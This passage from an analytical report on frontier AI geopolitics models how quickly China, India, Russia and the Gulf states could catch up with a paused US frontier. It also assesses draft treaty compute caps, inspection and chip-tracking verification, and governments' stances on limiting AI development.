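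follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by diffusion. The follower has plenty to copy when the gap is wide, but as it approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy, until only its own research moves it forward.

The next table gives an example with a six-month lead, a = 0.20 and δ = 0.13. Capability is in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

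| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower was keeping pace before the halt, so the simple arithmetic would have it catch up in six months. It needs 12 because its speed falls by four-fifths along the way. In general, from a starting gap G₀, the catch-up time is

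T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

But the 12 months and the six months are both inputs to Gan's calculation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed them as judgments. Gan then calculated that for the two figures to be consistent, copying would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

In the full version of the model, computing power also grows and better AI models speed up research. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Gan tries a series of followers that do more of their own research and copy less. All but the last start at the same speed.

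| Follower's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Share of initial progress from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

The first column converts research speed into the computing power that would produce it. The last follower needs less than six months to match six months of the leader's progress because chips have become more plentiful since the leader made that progress.

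Gan's main case therefore describes a follower with much less research capacity than China. If the top Chinese laboratories have a sixteenth of the Americans' computing power, they would take nine or ten months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Other estimates of the gap between individual laboratories are as low as 3.5 to one, and at that ratio catching up would take about seven months. Seven to ten months seems more reasonable for China than 12, though it relies on the same untested assumptions.

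Slowing down is much safer than stopping. In Gan's model, a follower can never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. For China, that speed would be between a quarter and a little over half of the American companies' full speed. At half speed, American companies might therefore stay ahead indefinitely instead of for 14 months. But in the example with the six-month lead, their lead would shrink to about two months' worth of progress, which leaves little room for mistakes.

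The risk also depends on when the leaders slow down. Gan simulated an American slowdown while the follower kept racing. A monthly ceiling on risk slowed American development mostly near the end, which let the follower catch up just when both sides' models were most dangerous and raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%. A rule that spread the delay over the whole period, by giving 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety, lowered the chance to 41%. Gan assumed a 75% risk from American development at full speed, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

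### Nine times the chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that Amodei's limit should be based on the American lead in computing power, not the lead in models. The lead in models is a few months, and China could erase much of it by stealing weights or copying methods. The lead in computing power is about nine to one and would take years to erase. The chip estimates for November 2026 suggest a ratio closer to six to one when they include the chips that China rents abroad, which is still a very large lead.

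Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could therefore keep pace using only a fraction of its chips, and use the rest for safety and security. In Parrack's version of pacing, companies limit research but keep deploying AI. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI for businesses and the armed forces.

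Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might slow progress only a little. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these setbacks.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that national totals matter less than how much computing power a country can concentrate in one laboratory. China has perhaps 6 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI would have about 4 million if its stock has grown at the same rate as the world's. By Gan's formula, a laboratory with all of China's chips could catch up with OpenAI in about four months if OpenAI halted.

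But pooling would be very difficult. China's chips are of many kinds, about a fifth are in other countries, and most companies need theirs to serve customers. The United States could respond by pooling some of its own 35 million chips. However, Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* finds that current rules don't protect America's relative advantage. Still, only large sales would change the balance. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for would have reduced the American advantage from about six to one to five to one. American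 companies would also keep adding chips while they paced their research, but several such orders a year would be a much bigger problem.

Finally, Parrack asks what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident. The advantage in research speed suggests it could regain the lead, for example by using twice as much computing power for research as China does. Gan's simulation partly supports this. In it, a follower overtakes a leader that pauses for 36 months, but the leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. However, the simulated follower is very weak on its own, and a temporary Chinese lead could do harm before it ended.

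The leaders' advantage in chips makes a strong case for slowing down but a weaker one for stopping, because chips can't speed up research at a laboratory that isn't doing any.

### How large a lead is enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seems to imply that the larger the lead, the better.

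In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the lead, to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". An official who thinks this way with a nine-month lead could easily still think so with an 18-month lead.

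Qian expects people to keep worrying that China will catch up, almost no matter how large the measured lead is, because the worry also rests on China's talent and electricity. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. China's advantage in talent is doubtful, though. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much.

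By this arithmetic, a lead is large enough if it lasts as long as the safety work takes. An extra year, the lower end of what Amodei wants, requires a 12-month lead over a follower moving at full speed, and the present lead is seven to nine months. Supply controls might make up part of the difference. In Gan's main case, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 15, and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

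This does not answer Qian's political point, because no government has promised to slow down once the lead reaches a certain size. Also, if American companies widen the lead by letting AI speed up their research, they reach the dangerous levels sooner, which pacing is supposed to prevent.

Bauschard adds that a lead is hard to judge without specifying which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it would last. Bauschard also cites a warning that an overwhelming American lead could lead China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting.

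### India, Russia and the Gulf

While China keeps going, the countries further behind don't limit how long the US could slow down. Even at the frontier's old pace, the UAE would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, Russia 20 and India 20 to 28. They would take longer than that, because they rely on the leaders' methods and models for much of their progress.

For a follower that gets no further help, Gan's formula reduces to

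T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × √R)

where L is the lag in months and R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. The table sets the leader's at 4 million H100-equivalents. It generously gives each follower all the chips in its national figure, for a single research programme.

| Country | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Lag of its own best model | Catch-up time from its own model | Catch-up time from Chinese weights |
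|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 88,000 (licensed) | 12 months | 26 months | 20 months |
| Russia | 40,000–95,000 (a guess) | 20 months | 29–36 months | 20–25 months |
| India | 88,000 | 24 months | 31 months | 20 months |

Even these times may be too short, because they assume that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Russia can't buy chips legally and has little prospect of sustaining that growth. If its stock of chips stayed constant, it would need roughly six to ten years, starting from its own model. India's figure assumes a national effort. The start-up Sarvam, with the 4,096 chips it has used for training, would need more than four and a half years.

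The last column covers followers that China supplies with models. A laboratory that starts from Chinese weights is only about seven months behind the frontier, whatever its own record, so the three countries' catch-up times become much more similar. Each country would still need at least 20 months to catch up, and China would have caught up by then.

These times would matter more if China slowed down as well. American and Chinese companies could then pause for perhaps a year and a half before a third country caught up, provided that no one supplied it with many more chips.

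China could shorten that time considerably. A Russian laboratory with Chinese model weights and 600,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what China may now have, would need only about 11 months. But supplying them would take most of the chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. While China is racing, it would do better to give those chips to its own laboratories. Russian buyers already face years-long waits for much smaller orders.

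## Could a country behind the frontier break an international limit on AI development?

Nearly every country that trains its own large models could break a low cap on training compute within days or weeks. Surpassing the leaders' existing models would be much harder, even if the leaders had stopped developing new ones, and only a few countries could do it. By the estimates in the previous section, China would need seven to ten months, and India, Russia or the UAE would need at least 20 months.

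### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

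| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
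| Research on better general training methods or AI chips | Controlled or forbidden |

Countries would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They could keep running existing models. A technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making tools to countries outside the treaty. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable all its registered clusters.

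### How the level of the cap decides who can break it

The table shows how long two stocks of chips would take to reach different caps, using the formula and 40% utilisation from the section on computing power. The smaller stock is the 4,096 H100s on which Sarvam trained its models, and the larger is 88,000 H100-equivalents, the full amount the United States has licensed for each of the Gulf companies G42 and HUMAIN.

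| Cap | 4,096 H100s | 88,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | One week | Eight hours |
| 10^25 | Ten weeks | Three days |
| 10^26 | Two years | Five weeks |
| 10^27 | 20 years | 11 months |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would let Sarvam's cluster reach their cap of 10^24 in about three days.

That cap is roughly 1/2,500 of the estimated compute for a frontier training run in mid-2026, and several countries behind the frontier have already reached or passed it. Russia's GigaChat 3 Ultra and the UAE's K2 Horizon used two to three times the compute it allows, and India's Sarvam 105B was about at the limit. Saudi Arabia's adaptation of a Chinese model exceeded the separate cap on further training. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require monitoring laboratories in all four countries, as well as in the United States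 and China.

Most of the next tier of countries would fall far short of a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Finishing a training run of that size in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, and only the United States and China clearly have that many. A Gulf state or India could exceed the cap by committing all its chips to one run for most of a year, but a project that large would be hard to hide.

A high cap on training compute may not limit AI models' abilities very much. Even under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot AI could have trained Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit partly because developers had trained near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek R1, with only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

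Breaking a low cap is not very dangerous in itself. Sarvam 105B performs like a frontier model from 2024, and another model like it would add little to what anyone can already download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as the time a country needs to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities. India's breakout time is about a week for a training run of 10^24 FLOP and at least 20 months for passing today's frontier.

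### Gan's agreement game

Gan models an agreement between the United States and China to stop AI development as a game between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both continue safety research but halt capability research for 36 months, so the gap between their models stays the same.

But the leader and the follower both keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts later has more computing power and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months if the follower restarted as soon as the pause began, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

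Each government gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from standing still while the other side advances. Without monitoring, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Inspections can change that. If inspectors would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of catching the project in time is

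P = 1 − e^(−mw)

A country that cheats and gets caught ends up in an open race, worth 1.0 to it, while cheating undetected is worth 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the probability of getting caught, P, reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the value of cooperating.

As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep P at 32%, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the required monitoring costs more than 1.5 once the response time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

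| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has 7% of the leader's computing power | 8.0 |
| The follower has 18% | 2.5 |
| The follower has 50% | Never starts |

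Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both sides. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation never breaks down in the example, because by month 31.8 too little of the pause is left for a cheating country to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, without evidence for their size. The example also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the leader can restart at once, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The direction of each change is therefore more informative than the exact month.

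The follower in the main example is much weaker than China, as in Gan's catch-up estimates. The 7% row fits China better and gives about eight months of cooperation. If the top American laboratories have only 3.5 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, an agreement could barely start unless monitoring became cheaper.

Deterrence is also a low standard, because a secret project would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. That is far too high for a treaty meant to prevent even one breakout. Reducing the chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

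Gan also questions whether the leader would restart after catching a cheat. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader might prefer to stay paused and fall behind. With risks that high, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

However, overtaking a paused leader may not gain a country much. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

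The response time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China limit the world's yearly chip production, partly to prevent a rapid breakout. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking if its computing power stopped growing, so a limit on new chips could do more to preserve an agreement than a stricter limit on training.

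### Countries outside the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement but that some weaker AI powers stay out. Those could include Russia, India, the Gulf states, Brazil and Indonesia.

In Finke's main case, a country outside the agreement has been far behind but has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and has just started building a data centre for them. The signatories want to be free to resume development before that country catches up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke proposes letting signatories withdraw with four months' notice.

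Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, so a signatory could remain bound for eight months after the newcomer's data centre opened. The signatory would also have to give up its chips before leaving. The proposals differ because Finke wants signatories to be able to stay ahead of an outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop the outsider and consider any race to superintelligence unacceptable.

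Finke's calculation works only for a cap near the frontier, where a newcomer needs a very large data centre. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, many outsiders already have enough chips to exceed it, so no notice period would be short enough to let signatories leave before a breach. Signatories would also have little reason to leave over such a small training run.

A short notice period makes it easier for every signatory to leave. One that regretted joining could use a weak outsider's chip purchase as an excuse. Withdrawal clauses in nuclear treaties give members wide discretion. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not recognise that withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

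Denying chips to outsiders is the best way to remove that chance. Starting from Chinese model weights, Russia would need roughly three to five years to catch up with a halted frontier if it got no new chips, compared with an estimated 20 to 25 months if its chip stock kept growing. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

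The harsher penalties for breaking a limit are less convincing against some of these countries. India and Russia have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a data centre near Moscow to stop a training run. The threat of bombing would be more credible against Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, but they pose less danger because they have much less experience of training large models.

### What inspectors could detect

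Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The next table gives the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose for finding existing clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding the cluster | Can satellites help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Three hours | Day 1 | Yes |
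| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | Four months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | Two years | Year 2 | No |

For the smaller clusters, authorities would depend on sales records, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty would offer asylum to people who report violations. Countries could also ask for surprise inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours.

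The inspection rules have a serious gap because the United States and China must both consent to every surprise inspection, which means each could veto an inspection of its own sites. These two countries have the best chance of a breakout, and they would have to rely largely on spying to check on each other.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives less reason for optimism than the timetable. It concludes that inspectors could find most sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site with 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months, but would need two years for a run of the size estimated for mid-2026.

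*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, because hidden sites are hard to find. Very few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the production line. Tracking chips also helps against developers who spread one training run across several small sites.

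Counting new chips does not show where older ones went, and sales records for chips smuggled into China are likely to be false or incomplete. An agreement with China would therefore begin with many chips that the United States could not account for, and China would have similar doubts about secret American sites.

Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing. One promising method restricts the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can run a finished model but can't efficiently train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, but most of their other methods need years of development.

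The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Such an agreement would be intrusive and expensive, but still possible if leaders were frightened enough.

### Better algorithms and open weights

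Inspectors can count chips, but better training methods let a country do more with the same number. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years 16 H100s could do what takes about 4,000 today. After about seven years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's estimated frontier runs.

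Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

But a small team can develop a new method without a large data centre. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this would not reveal methods a country developed and used only at secret sites. A country with strong engineers and few chips, such as Russia, would have good reason to develop methods in secret.

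Open weights cause a more immediate problem. Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, so the treaty only limits further training of them, to 10^23 FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' own assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no registration, could reach that limit in about ten weeks. A violator could therefore change an open model substantially without appearing on the register.

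Running open models may matter even more. The draft treaty permits this because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that the treaty would need stricter controls once models could. Amodei's account of how much AI now speeds up the development of new models suggests that frontier models may already be able to, and Kimi K3 is only about six months behind the frontier. A treaty signed today would probably have to require monitoring of how countries use existing models as well as what they train.

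### The comparison with nuclear weapons

A country has nuclear latency if it already has the materials and skills to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly. The UAE or India would be in a similar position under an AI treaty, because they would have trained engineers and thousands of chips that they had agreed not to use for large training runs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both need a scarce input and large facilities that others can detect. The similarity is a good argument for registering chips and inspecting data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

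The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker once someone has built a dangerous model. A country that obtains a bomb's design still needs uranium or plutonium, but a country that obtains a model's weights has the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models spread cheaply after their weights become public. Physics also determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as methods improve.

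Four countries have built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea built its weapons after announcing its withdrawal. Many people consider the treaty a success because so few countries have the bomb. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure. But an agreement that aimed only to slow the leaders for a year or two could survive a few small breaches, because most of the countries likely to commit them would still be far behind when it ended.

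## Would these governments support limits on frontier AI?

The governments of countries that lag the frontier are unlikely to support a cap on AI capabilities soon. In their joint statements of 2025 and 2026, they mostly asked for more access to AI. The United States and China would have to lead any agreement on a cap, and both resist slowing down.

### What a follower gains and loses

If American companies used AI to speed up their research, their lead could grow several times larger within months. A government that expected this would benefit from a limit that stopped everyone today, but one that expected to catch up within a year would give up its chance to lead by accepting it.

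The level of the limit matters just as much. A limit near today's largest training runs would leave India years of room to grow. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an Indian laboratory could use only 3.3 trillion tokens to train a 50-billion-parameter model that applies all its parameters to each token. That is a fifth of the text Sarvam planned to use. The leaders would keep the far more capable models they already had.

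Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, but Indians would lose the better models that foreign companies would otherwise have built.

This loss may be small. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in January 2026 that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle nearly 95% of real-world uses, according to ABP Live's *India's AI Model Focused On Scale, ROI And Access*. Qwen 3.8 27B offers some support for his claim, since it nearly matches much larger models on a general index. But developers often distil small models from large ones, so a limit on the largest models would eventually slow progress in small ones too.

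### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known bargain of this kind. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to build any, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. In an AI version, countries behind the frontier would accept a limit on training, and the leading countries would share useful models or chips and restrain themselves too.

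Indian leaders compare AI with nuclear technology in general more than with this treaty. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that both technologies have immense power to destroy but can also be used for good, according to The Business Times' *At an AI summit, India tries to find a way*.

In October, Vaishnaw named the nuclear industry, where countries agreed on common principles, as a template for AI. He said that humans must control AI models and agents, and that there must be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). He also announced a consultation on an AI law, although the government had said in December 2025 that it was not planning such a law. This is a real change, but a way to stop systems that go out of control is different from a cap on how capable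 they may become.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, thinks the comparison with nuclear technology is flawed because that technology had very few users, whereas everybody will have a stake in AI, he says in Business Today's *'AI is mother of all technologies'*. He still wants regulation and guardrails. His point makes a bargain harder to strike, because a limit on AI's dangerous abilities would take away useful ones as well. A model that is good at repairing software is often good at attacking it, whereas a country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations.

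India has also long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. The draft AI treaty, with its American and Chinese inspectors, would invite the same objection.

The Indian Express' *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* recounts how the physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955 and argued that developing countries should have access to the technology. By the mid-1970s India was isolated, and its civilian nuclear programme stagnated. The article credits Bhabha with understanding that only countries with their own capacity can shape international rules. A government that believes this will want to train large models before it agrees to any limit on them.

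### What the BRICS governments have asked for

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders set out common guidelines on AI, which cover only non-military uses. They declared that all countries have the right "to benefit from, develop, and use AI", called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in global rules.

The leaders asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. They wanted companies to develop it ethically and use it to speed up economic growth, and they warned that it could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence if only a few actors controlled it. They did not propose slowing its development. Their statement could be compatible with a high ceiling that applied to everyone, but it would be much harder to reconcile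 with the draft treaty, which would deny chips to most outsiders.

Brazil, the host, complained most bluntly about concentration. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that President Lula said AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires.

At the next BRICS summit, in New Delhi in September 2026, the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement. The AI passages quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) cover wider access to AI, safety, security and risk reduction, but again include no limit on development.

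At the summit, Xi Jinping proposed a shared cloud platform and a BRICS open-source AI community in which China would support cooperation on large language models and training courses. A Hindustan Times editorial describes the plan as including pooled computing power. That may overstate the plan, because *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) reports that the platform is for digital-skills training, technological exchanges and cooperation between industries.

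The summit documents don't specify which models members would share, where the servers would be or who would take part, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The leaders' declaration does not mention the plan, which ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes as a sign that India, the UAE and others have not fully embraced it. The omission is weak evidence of this, because Xi gave the speech a day after the declaration came out. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and can propose the plan again.

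India and France have suggested an alternative, which the Hindustan Times editorial describes as AI that is independent of the big technology powers and rooted in democratic values, with open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing. The editorial prefers this to China's offer because Chinese law requires models to align with the state's objectives. But neither country has a frontier model to share, and the framework the editorial describes does not involve slowing anyone's AI development.

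India had tried to build a wider consensus at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, but its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers made separate pledges there to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more under-represented languages (Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). Both measures could help countries such as India use AI better, but neither limits the companies' development of new models.

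### China's objection to pacing

Chinese state media treat Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development as a way to hold China back. Global Times called it an attempt to "contain" China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet affiliated with state television, accused Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to take control of the rules.

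Anthropic has given the Chinese side reason to read the proposal this way. In an earlier policy paper, it argued that tighter controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies, and that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. If China accepted a slowdown once that lead was in place, it would be agreeing to stay one to two years behind instead of six or seven months.

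The objection is also convenient for China. Its laboratories want American chips, so its government would probably oppose export controls even if nobody had connected them with safety. And we can't infer from the objection whether China would accept a limit that came without export controls.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for human control of AI, what amounts to a ban on weapons that kill without human intervention, and a "non-discriminatory environment" for technology, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*.

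In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, with 29 founding countries. Vishnoi reports that they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India, the United States or the European Union. A year earlier, all the BRICS leaders had agreed to avoid fragmented governance "at all costs" and to work through the UN.

The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* argues that neither China nor the United States wants to slow the frontier. It says the Chinese party's control over laboratories limits what models may say but not how fast they become more capable. Xi told Trump that the rivalry was a race in which each side catches up with the other. If he believes this, he would see a freeze as a loss. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States is ahead. He said in September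 that it was "leading by at least a year", a larger lead than most measurements show, and would not slow down (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### The US-China talks

The US and China do discuss AI risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first round of talks in New York on 20 September 2026. At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, had urged the two sides to discuss pacing at that dialogue, but the published results don't include it.

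In November Bessent said he also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

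Kumari describes several levels of global agreement that Amodei considers possible. The narrowest is a ban on certain dangerous uses. Wider ones would add tests for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The understanding in Shenzhen is at the narrow end, and the planned exchange on testing could be a step towards the next level. A working incident channel could make later agreements easier, because each side would have some evidence of whether the other reports honestly.

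### Does a country's position follow from its lag?

If governments' policies were determined by how far their countries lag, equally lagging countries would want similar policies. The table compares the lag of each country's own models in December 2026 with its government's conduct.

| Country | Lag | Conduct on AI governance | Main outside supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6–7 months | Founded WAICO; rejects Amodei's pacing plan | Nvidia chips, partly rented or smuggled |
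| UAE | About 12 months | Joined in the Rio statement; invests in computing power | American chips |
| Russia | About 20 months | Joined in the Rio statement; founding member of WAICO | Chinese model weights |
| India | 20–28 months | Joined in the Rio statement; stayed out of WAICO; wants global principles | American chips |
| Saudi Arabia | At least 28 months (a rough guess) | Has not formally joined BRICS; invests in computing power | American chips, Chinese weights |
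| Brazil | Unknown | Joined in the Rio statement; founding member of WAICO | American chips and foreign weights |

How far a country lags the frontier explains little about its government's position. India and Russia are about equally far behind, but Russia joined China's organisation and India did not. The UAE and Saudi Arabia behave alike, although their own models are probably more than a year apart.

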